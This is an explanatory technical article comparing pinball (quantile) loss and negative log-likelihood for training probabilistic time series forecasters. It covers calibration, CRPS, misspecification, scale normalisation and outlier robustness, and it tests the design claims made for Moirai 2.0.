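# Quantile Loss and Negative Log-Likelihood for Training Probabilistic Forecasters

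## What are quantile loss and negative log-likelihood?

A probabilistic forecast gives the probabilities of the values that a future quantity may take, while a point forecast gives a single number. Weather services, central banks and epidemiologists publish probabilistic forecasts because their users need to know the risk of a bad outcome as well as the most likely one. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) cites the Bank of England's quarterly inflation report as an example. A forecasting model, today often a neural network, learns from past data by minimising a loss function, a formula that measures the mismatch between a forecast and the outcome. Quantile loss, or pinball loss, trains a model to output a few chosen quantiles of the future value. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) trains it to output the parameters of a probability distribution,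 such as the centre and width of a bell curve.

### One forecast in two forms

Suppose the operator of a web service wants to know how many requests per second a server will receive between 2 and 3 p.m. tomorrow. One model predicts nine quantiles. Another predicts a Gaussian distribution using two numbers, a mean of 100 and a scale of 20. The scale, written σ, sets the width of a predicted distribution, and for a Gaussian it is the standard deviation. The table uses invented figures, and its second row gives the quantiles of this Gaussian.

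| Quantile level | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-quantile forecast | 80 | 85 | 90 | 94 | 98 | 103 | 110 | 120 | 140 |
| Gaussian, mean 100, scale 20 | 74 | 83 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 105 | 110 | 117 | 126 |

The quantile at level τ is the value that the outcome is at or below with probability τ. The 0.9 quantile, or P90, of the first forecast is 140, so demand should exceed 140 in one out of ten such hours. Formally, the τ-quantile is the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ τ, where F(x) is the probability that the outcome is at most x (the cumulative distribution function).

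The nine-quantile forecast is lopsided, which no Gaussian can be. Its P90 is 42 above the median and its P10 is only 18 below. But the Gaussian is a complete distribution, so the operator can compute any quantity from it, such as a P99 of 147 or a 0.6% chance that demand exceeds 150. The nine quantiles give a one-in-ten chance that demand exceeds 140 but don't specify how far above 140 it may go.

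The two models can be identical except for the output head, the last layers of the network, which turn its internal state into a forecast. A quantile head outputs one number for each chosen quantile level, while a distribution head outputs the parameters of a distribution.

### Pinball loss and why it yields a quantile

For a quantile level τ, a forecast q and an outcome y, the pinball loss is

L_τ(y, q) = τ (y − q) if y ≥ q

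L_τ(y, q) = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

At P90, each unit of under-prediction adds 0.9 to the loss and each unit of over-prediction adds 0.1. If the forecast is 140, the loss is 9 when demand is 150 and 1 when demand is 130. At the median, the loss is half the absolute error in either direction.

The training data contain the demand of each past hour and never its true P90, because nobody observes a quantile. The unequal costs are enough to make the model find it. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, proves this in two lines, starting from the expected loss of a fixed forecast q when the outcome Y has distribution F:

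E[L_τ(Y, q)] = τ ∫_{y>q} (y − q) dF(y) + (1 − τ) ∫_{y<q} (q − y) dF(y)

Raise q by a very small amount. With probability F(q) the outcome lies below the forecast, and the over-prediction grows at a cost of 1 − τ per unit. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above, and the under-prediction shrinks at a saving of τ per unit. The derivative is therefore

(1 − τ) F(q) − τ (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

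This derivative is negative when F(q) is below τ and positive when F(q) is above it, so the expected loss falls until q reaches the τ-quantile and rises afterwards.

Suppose demand takes the values 80, 90, 100, 110 and 160 with equal probability, and τ is 0.7. A forecast of 100 under-predicts two of the values, for a loss of 0.7 × (10 + 60) = 49, and over-predicts two others, for a loss of 0.3 × (20 + 10) = 9, so the average loss over the five values is 11.6. The average loss is 10.6 for a forecast of 110, 11.6 for 120 and 15.6 for 160. The minimum is at 110, which is the 0.7-quantile because 60% of the probability lies at or below 100 and 80% lies at or below 110. The average loss changes by 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 per unit between 100 and 110 and by 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 per unit between 110 and 160, which agrees with the derivative.

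When τ is exactly 0.8, the slope between 110 and 160 is zero, so every forecast in that range has the same loss. By convention, statisticians take the smallest, 110. High quantiles can be hard to estimate for a similar reason. Where observations are sparse, the loss changes little over a wide range of forecasts, so the estimate is imprecise.

Koenker traces the unequal linear loss back at least to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1888. Bassett and Koenker (1978) made it a general method in *Regression Quantiles* by extending the minimisation from a single sample to the linear model, where the quantile varies with explanatory variables. Koenker knows of nobody before them who had thought it worthwhile to fit any quantile other than the median in this way. Their estimator is useful to a planner because close to a fraction τ of the observations fall below the fitted line. If the model has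 p coefficients, including an intercept, and is fitted to n observations, then, barring coincidences in the data, between τn − p and τn of them lie strictly below the line. With 1,000 past hours, three coefficients and τ = 0.9, between 897 and 900 of the hours lie below the fitted P90. This holds for the data used in the fit, but can fail if demand changes afterwards.

A neural forecaster replaces the linear formula with a network, and its training loss adds up the pinball losses at several quantile levels. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) describes a time series foundation model from Salesforce, meaning a large model pretrained on many series that forecasts new series without being retrained. Its loss is the unweighted average of the pinball losses at the levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The loss does not by itself keep the nine outputs in order, so for some inputs a network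 can return a P80 larger than its P90. *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, a literature review of neural forecasters, lists this quantile crossing among the weaknesses of the approach. Another weakness is that the designer must fix the levels before training. A user who later needs P95 from a model trained on P10 to P90 must retrain it or extrapolate.

### Negative log-likelihood and distribution heads

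A distribution head describes a probability density p, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability that the outcome falls there. The negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the height of that curve at the value that occurred:

NLL = −log p(y)

A forecast that puts high density on the actual outcome has a low NLL. Minimising the total NLL over a training set is the same as maximising the joint density of all the observations, which is maximum likelihood estimation.

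For a Gaussian whose mean μ(x) and scale σ(x) both depend on the inputs x (the hour, the day of the week, recent demand), the loss becomes

NLL = ½ log(2π σ(x)²) + (y − μ(x))² / (2 σ(x)²)

The first term grows with the scale, so it penalizes width whatever the outcome. The second is the squared error measured in units of the scale, and it penalizes a narrow forecast that misses. For the forecast with mean 100, if demand is exactly 100, the loss is 3.9 at a scale of 20 and 3.2 at a scale of 10, so the narrower forecast does better. If demand is 140, the losses are 5.9 and 11.2. Balancing the two terms lets the model learn a width, although the data never contain one. Setting the derivative of the expected loss with respect to σ to zero gives σ² = E[(Y − μ)²], and doing the same for μ gives the mean of Y.

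A Gaussian trained this way therefore estimates the conditional mean and variance, whatever shape the true distribution has. Its quantiles are computed from these estimates, so the P90 is μ + 1.28σ. These quantiles are exactly right when the true distribution is Gaussian, but when it belongs to another family (misspecification), they can be wrong even with unlimited data. The five equally likely demands above have a mean of 108 and a standard deviation of 27.9. The Gaussian that minimizes NLL has a 0.7-quantile of 123, compared with the true value of 110, and a P90 of 144, compared with the true value of 160. A planner who provisions for the Gaussian's P90 would be short in one hour out of five.

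When the chosen family is right, maximising likelihood gives more precise quantile estimates than minimising quantile loss, because it uses every observation to estimate every quantile. For a large sample of n Gaussian outcomes, the P90 computed from the fitted mean and scale has a variance of about 1.8σ²/n. The P90 that minimises pinball loss on the same sample has a variance of about 2.9σ²/n, so it needs about 60% more data for the same precision. Quantile loss is less efficient here because it assumes less about the shape of the distribution.

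Designers have added more distribution families to make misspecification less likely. The review of neural forecasters starts with Nix and Weigend, who in 1994 trained networks to output a Gaussian mean and variance, and then covers several alternatives. A Student-t head has a third parameter, the degrees of freedom, which controls how slowly the tails thin out. Low values make extreme outcomes far more likely than under a Gaussian of similar width. A negative binomial head suits counts, such as units sold. A mixture head outputs several component distributions and weights that sum to one. Its density is the weighted sum of the component densities, and the NLL is minus the logarithm of that sum. Mixtures can be skewed or have two peaks, so they can model the load on a server that is either nearly idle or running a nightly batch job.

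Quantiles of a mixture generally have no simple formula, so forecasters often estimate them by simulation. The first Moirai model had a mixture head and typically drew 100 samples for each time step, according to Liu and colleagues. A P90 estimated from 100 samples depends on about the ten highest, and a P99 on the highest one or two. This sampling noise adds to any error in the predicted distribution, and drawing more samples reduces only the noise.

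### Scoring a whole distribution

Both losses belong to a broader theory of how to judge probabilistic forecasts. A scoring rule assigns a penalty S(P, y) to a forecast distribution P when the outcome is y. It is proper if a forecaster who believes the outcome follows the distribution Q minimises the expected penalty by reporting Q, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) shows that this matters for training as well as evaluation, because only a strictly proper rule guarantees that minimising the expected loss leads to the true conditional distribution and no other. NLL is strictly proper, and maximum likelihood is the special case of the paper's general estimation method that uses the logarithmic score.

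Impropriety is easy to overlook in a scoring rule that penalises both inaccuracy and excess width. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss one that statisticians had used to choose between models, the squared error of the predicted mean plus the predicted variance. Because the variance only adds to the penalty, the forecaster does best by reporting a variance of zero whatever the real uncertainty. The Gaussian NLL avoids this by dividing the squared error by σ². Its expected value is lowest at the true scale, so when a network trained with NLL still shrinks its scale towards zero, the cause must lie in the finite data, the model or the optimisation.

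The pinball loss at a single level is proper but not strictly proper, as *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) points out, because many distributions share the same P90. Adding up all levels removes the ambiguity. The result is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which researchers usually define through the cumulative distribution function F of the forecast:

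CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise, so the score measures how far the forecast's cumulative curve lies from the step that a perfect forecast would have drawn. A change of variable from the threshold x to the level τ = F(x) turns it into

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ L_τ(y, Q(τ)) dτ

where Q(τ) is the forecast's τ-quantile. Gouttes, Rasul and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks*, credit this form to Laio and Tamea. CRPS has the same unit as the data, here requests per second, and for a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error, which lets an analyst compare the two kinds of forecast directly.

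A model trained on nine evenly spaced quantile levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, minimises an approximation to CRPS. For a Gaussian forecast with mean 100 and scale 20 and a demand of 140, the exact CRPS is 29.1. Summing the nine pinball losses, multiplying by the spacing of 0.1 and doubling gives 28.8. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) replaces the CRPS integral with the same kind of sum but drops the spacing, which only rescales the loss. The total is close in this example, but the sum leaves out both tails. Levels above 0.9 carry no weight in training, so a model can do well on the nine-level loss without learning to predict the P99.

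A score also combines two qualities of a forecast, calibration and sharpness. A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so a calibrated P90 is exceeded one time in ten. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distribution is, and it depends on the forecast alone. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and they use a simulation to show why calibration alone is too weak a test. In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation draws a number μ from a standard Gaussian, then an outcome from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and reports that second Gaussian. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always reports a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. Both are calibrated, but the climatological forecast is about 40% wider than the ideal one. For the server, a climatological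 forecast would give the yearly distribution of demand at both noon and midnight.

Strictly proper scores reward both qualities, and they all rank the true distribution first when it is among the candidates. However, Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores rank flawed forecasters differently even with infinite data, and every trained model is flawed to some degree. Choosing between pinball loss and NLL therefore partly means choosing which flaws to tolerate.

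### The claim made for Moirai 2.0

Liu and colleagues made that choice when they replaced the first Moirai's mixture head and NLL with a quantile head and pinball loss. In their technical report, published in November 2025 after the model's release, they justify the change with four claims in a short paragraph, without measurements. Their ablation study adds the design changes step by step, but it measures only the new loss's effect on average accuracy, which cannot separate the four claims, so each needs its own test.

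1. Quantile loss "can directly optimize operational quantiles", with P90 for capacity planning as the example. The derivation above supports this for any level that is in the training loss. In Moirai 2.0, P90 is one of nine levels with equal weight by default, and it is also the highest.

2. Quantile loss handles asymmetric penalties naturally. At level τ it charges under-prediction and over-prediction in the ratio τ to 1 − τ, which is nine to one at P90. Whether that suits a planner depends on whether the planner's own costs stand in a similar ratio.

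3. Quantile loss trains more stably, whereas NLL may suffer from variance collapse (a predicted scale that shrinks towards zero although the outcome is still uncertain), from the opposite explosion, or from unstable gradients when outliers occur. The gradient is the derivative that training follows at each step. For pinball loss it is always −τ or 1 − τ with respect to the forecast, however large the miss. For a Gaussian NLL the gradient with respect to the mean is the miss divided by σ², which has no upper limit.

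4. Quantile loss is "more robust to extreme tails". The phrase has two possible meanings. Extreme values in the training data may disturb the model less, or the model may predict extreme values better. A loss can have the first property and lack the second, and for a model whose levels end at 0.9 the second would have to come from somewhere other than its training loss.

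## Which forecasting errors does each loss punish more?

Moirai 2.0 lists asymmetric penalties among the advantages of quantile loss. This refers to the pinball loss at a single quantile level τ, which penalizes forecasts above and below the outcome differently. Losses on whole distributions, such as NLL and CRPS, have a separate asymmetry, which is that they penalize forecasts that are too wide and too narrow differently. Users set the ratio between over- and under-prediction penalties by choosing τ, whereas the asymmetry between too-wide and too-narrow forecasts is built into the loss.

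### Forecasts that are too high or too low

The nine-to-one ratio at P90 applies to the gap between a forecast and a single outcome, while the average penalty for an error in the P90 itself is much closer to symmetric. Suppose demand is Gaussian with mean 100 and scale 20, so the true P90 is 125.6. Forecasting this value gives an average pinball loss of 3.51. A forecast 10 lower averages 4.05, and a forecast 10 higher averages 3.86. The errors therefore add 0.54 and 0.35, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1.

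The slope of the expected loss, F(q) − τ, explains why. The extra loss from forecasting q instead of the true quantile z is the accumulated slope between them:

∫_z^q (F(x) − τ) dx ≈ ½ f(z) (q − z)²

Here f is the density of the outcome. The approximation is the same for errors in either direction. The actual losses still differ because outcomes are sparser above the P90 than below it, so F changes more slowly on the upper side. The nine-to-one weights determine where the minimum lies, and the local shape of the distribution determines which side of it is steeper. The weights therefore give little protection to a planner who fears that the model's P90 is too low, and that planner would do better to use a higher quantile level.

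### Forecasts that are too wide or too narrow

*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) compares forecasts that have the right shape but the wrong width. In its leading example, the outcome is standard normal and two forecasts have the correct mean, but one has twice the true variance and the other has half. The table gives the excess loss of each forecast, which is its expected loss minus that of the true distribution. The last three rows extend the comparison to pinball loss.

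| Loss | Variance doubled | Variance halved |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.097 | 0.153 |
| CRPS | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Pinball, average of nine deciles | 0.0100 | 0.0064 |
| Pinball, P90 only | 0.0196 | 0.0144 |
| Pinball, P99 only | 0.0064 | 0.0107 |

NLL penalizes the narrow forecast more than the wide one, while CRPS does the opposite. Values are comparable only within a row, because NLL and CRPS have different units.

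For every scale family, meaning a set of distributions that differ only by stretching, CRPS penalizes a forecast that is σ times too wide exactly σ times as much as one that is σ times too narrow. The excess CRPS is the integral ∫ (F − G)², where F and G are the cumulative distribution functions of the forecast and the truth, so swapping the two leaves it unchanged. It is also measured in the units of the data, so shrinking both distributions by a factor σ divides it by σ. If the forecast is σ times too wide, swapping it with the truth makes the truth σ times wider than the forecast. Shrinking both by σ then returns the truth to its original width, leaves the forecast σ times too narrow, and divides the excess by σ. Doubling the variance multiplies the scale by √2, which is the ratio of the two CRPS figures before rounding.

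This proof fails for NLL, whose excess changes when forecast and truth trade places. For a Gaussian forecast with scale s and a standard normal outcome, the excess is

log s + 1/(2s²) − ½

As s shrinks towards zero, the 1/(2s²) term makes the NLL excess grow without limit, whereas the excess grows only logarithmically as s increases. CRPS instead penalizes very wide forecasts more heavily, because its excess grows in proportion to their width but is only 0.23 for a forecast of zero width.

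Whether NLL punishes overestimates or underestimates more depends on the distribution family. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that it penalizes overestimating the scale less than underestimating it for the normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma distributions. The reverse holds for the inverse gamma, and NLL penalizes the two errors equally for the Cauchy, a bell-shaped curve with extremely heavy tails. The Student-t, a common output distribution in forecasting, is a Cauchy at one degree of freedom and approaches the normal as the degrees of freedom increase. For small errors, the gap between its two penalties, relative to their average, is (ν − 1)/(ν + 5) times its size for the normal, where ν is the degrees of freedom. At ν = 5 it is 40% as large. For the rate of a Poisson distribution, which models counts, NLL penalizes underestimates less. If the true rate is one event per hour,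 a forecast of two has an excess NLL of 0.31 and a forecast of one half has 0.19.

These comparisons match errors by ratio, setting a forecast scale of twice the true scale against one of half of it. Matching errors by difference reverses the Gaussian result for CRPS. When the true scale is 1, a forecast scale of 1.5 has an excess CRPS of 0.028, and a scale of 0.5 has an excess of 0.046. CRPS therefore favors overconfidence only when errors are matched by ratio. NLL penalizes the narrow forecast more than the wide one under both kinds of matching, so its penalty on overconfidence is the more robust finding.

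### Effects on the ranking of real forecasters

The asymmetry is large enough to change how forecasters rank. Buchweitz and colleagues used both losses to rank ten leading teams from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions of deaths in each US state. The four teams with the widest forecasts placed an average of two positions higher under NLL than under CRPS, while the four with the narrowest placed an average of 1.75 positions higher under CRPS. One team, SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete, was sixth under NLL and second under CRPS. In the M5 Uncertainty Competition, where teams forecast nine quantiles of retail sales, the rankings of the published entries shifted in the same directions.

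Both competitions stored quantiles, but NLL needs a density, so the researchers constructed one by joining the quantiles with a piecewise linear density and attaching exponential tails. Part of the NLL ranking therefore reflects their construction. A third test also depended on constructed densities. The researchers compared summer temperature extremes simulated by 30 climate models with observations, after smoothing both into densities with exponential tails and correcting each model's mean. At locations where a model's distribution was too wide, they replaced it with one too narrow by the same ratio, and the average CRPS excess fell for all 30 models. Where it was too narrow, they did the reverse, and the average NLL excess fell for all 30. The forecast and observed distributions in this test came from different families, so the pattern extends beyond the cases the theorems cover.

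### What happens with nine deciles

A loss averaged over the levels 0.1 to 0.9 favours narrow forecasts more than CRPS does, because it omits the tail levels, which penalise overconfidence most. In the table, the wide forecast's excess loss is 1.56 times the narrow one's on the nine-decile average, compared with 1.41 times on CRPS. At P99 the order reverses, and halving the variance adds 0.0107 to the loss while doubling it adds 0.0064.

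A model trained on nine deciles won't necessarily produce narrow forecasts. The table compares two fixed mistakes, and training can search for a forecast better than either. A quantile head can also move its P90 without moving its P60, so it need not accept an error at one level to reduce an error at another. The asymmetry affects the result only when some constraint, often the distribution family, prevents the model from fitting the true distribution.

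### When the model cannot fit the truth

Suppose the true density g lies outside the family being fitted. The expected NLL of a forecast density f splits into two parts: a term that depends only on g, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence from f to g,

KL(g‖f) = ∫ g(x) log (g(x)/f(x)) dx

The divergence is zero when f equals g and positive otherwise. Since training can change only f, minimising NLL means minimising the divergence. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) shows that, as the data grow, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the member of the family closest to g by this divergence, provided that there is a single closest member and some regularity conditions hold. Because the logarithm is weighted by g, the divergence becomes very large when the forecast gives almost no density to values that occur, which is why NLL penalises narrow Gaussians heavily. Spreading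 density over values that never occur is penalised only because it leaves less density for values that do.

Each pinball term, by contrast, is lowest at the true quantile it targets, whatever the shape of g. The true distribution therefore doesn't have to belong to an assumed family, although a network that is too small or trained on too little data can still miss the quantiles.

Suppose the server's demand is Gaussian with a mean of 100 and a scale of 10 in quiet hours and 40 in volatile ones. Both kinds of hour are equally common and the model can't tell them apart, so the true distribution is an equal mixture of the two Gaussians. If the model's head can output only one Gaussian, minimising NLL gives a scale of 29.2, the root mean square of 10 and 40, while minimising CRPS gives 22.9.

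| | P70 | P90 | P99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mixture | 109 | 134 | 182 |
| Gaussian fitted by NLL | 115 | 137 | 168 |
| Gaussian fitted by CRPS | 112 | 129 | 153 |

The Gaussian trained with NLL is too wide in the middle and too narrow in the tail, so a planner using its P70 would over-provision. The Gaussian trained with CRPS is closer at P70, but too low at P90 and far too low at P99. With unlimited data, a quantile head would output 109 for P70 and 134 for P90, but it would give no P99 unless its loss included that level. A head that could output a mixture of two Gaussians would get all three quantiles right with NLL.

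Both fitted scales exceed 20, the geometric mean of 10 and 40. For NLL, this is an example of a result Buchweitz and colleagues prove about changing conditions. If the future scale is equally likely to rise or fall by the same ratio, a forecaster who must report one normal distribution lowers the expected NLL by reporting a wider one than the training data suggest. They describe this as hedging against a strictly proper loss. The CRPS fit widens here too, so we can't infer the best compromise among several possible distributions from which error a loss punishes less when the true distribution is known.

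Matching the training loss to the evaluation loss often helps when the model is misspecified. *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues, 2020) shows this by fitting a Gaussian model to simulated financial returns with persistent volatility and heavier tails, drawn from a Student-t with three degrees of freedom. Over 5,000 new observations, the model fitted by log loss averaged 2.335 on log loss and 1.248 on CRPS, while the model fitted by CRPS averaged 2.452 and 1.233, so each did better on the loss used to fit it. On a likelihood-based score for the top tenth of outcomes, the log-loss fit had 0.574 and the CRPS fit 0.654, but a model fitted to that score did better than either, at 0.513. When the returns had 30 degrees of freedom, which is nearly Gaussian, the log-loss and CRPS fits tied on CRPS and differed by 0.003 on log loss.

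The benefit disappeared in the tails when the researchers fixed the model's mean at zero, which narrowed the range of distributions the loss could select. The version fitted to the lowest tenth of returns then scored 0.565 on that tenth, no better than the 0.564 of a version fitted to the highest tenth.

### Evidence from trained forecasting models

If these tendencies dominated in practice, models trained with pinball loss would be overconfident. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring how often outcomes fell inside the predicted intervals of five pretrained time series models with quantile heads, including Moirai 2.0. Across the nine deciles, the models' short-term forecasts were not consistently overconfident or underconfident, except on a dataset of monthly patent counts, where every method was overconfident.

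They then kept each model's internal layers and trained four new heads on the same data. The quantile, Student-t and mixture heads had nearly the same calibration error, but the Gaussian heads consistently gave intervals that were too wide. Adler and colleagues suspect that the Gaussian's limited flexibility is the cause. As in the example above, rare large misses can inflate the variance, which pushes the central quantiles apart. The Gaussian, Student-t and mixture heads were trained with the same loss, so the difference among them comes from the distribution family.

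*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a larger comparison of 14 models on 55 dataset configurations, found similar results. The average gap between stated and observed probabilities at the nine deciles was 4.8 to 5.4 percentage points for five models trained with NLL, and 5.0 to 7.4 for five trained with pinball loss. These models also differ in architecture and training data, and the measure ignores direction, so it can't reveal a small bias towards wide or narrow forecasts. Averages can also hide errors that cancel. When Moirai-Small, which has a mixture head, predicted pollution peaks in one dataset, 27% of the outcomes fell below its P10. Neither study's main results cover quantile levels above 0.9, where the losses differ most.

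### Units and normalisation

The losses also differ in how much weight they give to each series in a collection. Multiplying every value in a series and its forecast by 1,000 multiplies the pinball loss by 1,000. The NLL only rises by log 1,000, about 6.9, because the density is spread over a range 1,000 times as wide and falls to a thousandth of its height. This added constant has no effect on training.

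If two services have demand scales of 20 and 20,000 requests per second, forecasts with twice the true variance have an excess CRPS of 0.4 for the small service and 398 for the large one, but an excess NLL of 0.097 for both. A model trained on raw values with pinball loss would therefore lower its average loss almost entirely by improving on the large service. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, call a score locally scale invariant if a small error proportional to the outcome's scale receives the same penalty at every scale. The log score has this property. For CRPS and absolute error, the penalty grows in proportion to the scale, and for squared error it grows with the square of the scale.

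Dependence on scale can be desirable. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, where treating counties equally would give more weight to each person in a small county. An operator who pays for servers by the unit may likewise want errors on large services to count for more. But Buchweitz and colleagues point out that when a leaderboard averages CRPS over raw series, a forecaster who leaves out the large-scale series gets a better average than an equally skilled one who includes them.

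Developers of models for many series usually handle differences in scale by subtracting each series' mean and dividing by its standard deviation s, both computed from past values. With pinball loss, this gives each series a weight of 1/s. The loss remains proper because s depends on neither the forecast nor the outcome. Dividing by a reference forecast's score, as leaderboards often do, generally makes a score improper because that divisor depends on the outcome.

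The choice of normalisation affects accuracy. Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026), in *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?*, trained a 300-million-parameter model with pinball loss and varied only the normalisation. Using statistics from the whole training window gave the lowest training loss, partly because they leak information about values the model is supposed to predict. That advantage didn't carry over to about 115,000 test signals. One of the two best methods there used only the opening segment of the series. The other used only the values up to each point and applied an arcsinh transformation, which is close to the identity near zero and to a logarithm for large values.

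*Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arcsinh transformation in a nine-decile model from the monitoring company Datadog, whose request rates range from tens to millions per second. The transformation suits a quantile head because any increasing transformation preserves quantiles, so converting the P90 of the transformed value back gives the P90 of the original. If training measures the pinball loss in the transformed space, an error from 100 to 110 adds about as much loss as one from 10 to 11, so the loss on large values depends on their relative error. With a distribution head, the transformation also changes the distribution family, since a Gaussian in arcsinh space corresponds to a heavier-tailed and often skewed distribution in the original units.

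## What does an outlier do to each loss?

Demand data contain readings far from any sensible forecast, such as a burst of automatic retries or the output of a broken counter. Two of the claims made for Moirai 2.0 are that NLL can have unstable gradients on such readings and that quantile loss is more robust to them. Both claims are true when NLL uses a Gaussian distribution, but they are largely false when it uses a Student-t.

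### The gradient from one outlier

Let z = (y − μ)/σ be the distance of the outcome y from the forecast value μ in units of the scale σ, and suppose z is 10. The forecast value is the P90 for pinball loss, the mean for a Gaussian, and the location (the centre of the curve) for a Student-t. Setting σ to 1 makes the three losses comparable.

As before, the gradient of the pinball loss is −τ when the outcome is above the forecast, or −0.9 at P90. Because the gradient is negative, training raises the forecast.

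Leaving out a constant, the Gaussian NLL is log σ + z²/2. Raising μ by one unit lowers z by 1/σ, and raising log σ by a small amount lowers z by the same fraction of itself. The derivatives are therefore

∂NLL/∂μ = −z/σ

∂NLL/∂(log σ) = 1 − z²

When σ = 1 and an observation lies 10 standard deviations above the predicted mean (z = 10), the derivatives of the Gaussian negative log-likelihood are −10 with respect to μ and −99 with respect to log σ. The latter uses log σ because many networks output log σ, which keeps the scale positive.

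The Student-t density with ν degrees of freedom falls off as a power of z, and its NLL is log σ + ((ν + 1)/2) log(1 + z²/ν), again without the constant. The same steps give

∂NLL/∂μ = −(ν + 1) z / (σ(ν + z²))

∂NLL/∂(log σ) = 1 − (ν + 1) z² / (ν + z²)

With three degrees of freedom and z = 10, the two gradients are −40/103 = −0.39 and 1 − 400/103 = −2.9. *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) derives the same gradients, although the last line of its printed scale gradient is missing a power of σ. The table shows how the gradients change with distance.

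| Distance above the forecast value, in scale units | 1 | 3 | 10 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the pull on the P90, pinball loss | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Size of the pull on the mean, Gaussian | 1 | 3 | 10 | 90 |
| Size of the pull on the location, Student-t (ν = 3) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Gradient on the log-scale, Gaussian | 0 | −8 | −99 | −8,099 |
| Gradient on the log-scale, Student-t (ν = 3) | 0 | −2 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

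The gradient on the Gaussian mean grows in proportion to the error, and the gradient on its log-scale grows with the square of the error. For a Student-t with ν = 3, the gradient on the location peaks at 1.15 when the error is √3 scale units, then shrinks towards zero, while the gradient on the log-scale never falls below −ν. A distant outlier therefore moves a Student-t location less than it moves a pinball forecast.

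Gaussian and Student-t heads both train by maximum likelihood, but they respond differently to outliers because their tails have different shapes. An outcome's pull on the centre of a distribution is the slope of the log-density at that outcome. A Gaussian's log-density drops ever more steeply away from the centre, while a Student-t's flattens out. Pinball loss is also a negative log-likelihood, up to a constant, for an asymmetric Laplace distribution with a fixed scale and density proportional to exp(−L_τ(y, q)). Its log-density is a straight line on each side of q, so the pull there is constant.

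The comparison of 0.9 with 10 depends on units. Measuring the loss in original instead of normalised units multiplies the pinball gradient by the normalising constant. It leaves the NLL gradients unchanged, as *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes. The figures above therefore apply to training on normalised data, where a typical scale is near 1.

Training averages the gradient over a batch of readings, which reduces an outlier's effect but doesn't remove it. For ordinary Gaussian readings, 1 − z² averages zero with a standard deviation of 1.4, so its mean over a batch of 1,024 typically differs from zero by about 0.04. One reading at ten scale units shifts that mean by −0.097, and one at 90 units shifts it by −7.9. With the Student-t, the shift can't exceed 0.003 in size. Developers often clip the gradient, which means capping its overall length. This limits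 the damage from one batch, but it shrinks the ordinary readings' contribution along with the outlier's, and the outlier still sets the gradient's direction.

The pinball loss's constant gradient also has a drawback. Khwaja and colleagues observe that two misses differing by a factor of ten give pinball gradients of the same size, so the gradient indicates the direction of the error but not its magnitude. When a large miss is due to model error, the Gaussian gradient is more informative.

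### Can a learned scale absorb the outlier?

The figure of −10 assumes that the scale stays at 1. But the gradient of −99 on the log-scale pushes the scale up, and the pull on the mean weakens as it rises. Suppose the model could choose a scale for this reading alone. The loss log σ + r²/(2σ²), where r is the miss, is lowest at σ = |r|, where it equals

log |r| + ½

For an error of 10, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood falls from 50 at a scale of 1 to 2.8 at a scale of 10, and the size of its gradient with respect to the mean falls from 10 to 0.1. If the scale can adapt, the loss grows only logarithmically with the error, as the Student-t loss does, and more slowly than pinball loss.

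Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) build a forecaster on this argument in *Beyond Static Uncertainty*. Its scale head has a memory of recent volatility, so the predicted scale rises in turbulent periods and readings from those periods have less weight on the mean. In a simulation where the true scale switched between 0.1 and 1.0, the predicted scale had a correlation of 0.985 with the true scale. At those scales, an error of a given size pulls on the mean a hundred times less in the volatile state than in the calm one.

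The learned scale also did better in their tests on real data. On hourly electricity consumption forecast 96 steps ahead, the model had a CRPS of 0.069, compared with 0.363 for a version trained on squared error, which amounts to a fixed scale. The gap was much smaller on a dataset of electricity transformer readings, 0.252 against 0.287. When they replaced the Gaussian with a Student-t, CRPS on weather data worsened from 0.067 to 0.071. They argue that the Student-t's heavy tail accounts for extreme misses, which weakens the down-weighting that a rising scale provides. They did not inject isolated outliers or train a model with pinball loss in any of these tests.

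The argument holds only if the inputs contain some warning of the outlier. Wind power becomes erratic during a storm, but recent readings show the storm, so a model can widen its forecast in time. When a counter fails without warning, the model has to assign the same mean and scale to all the hours that look alike beforehand, even though only a few of them contain a spike.

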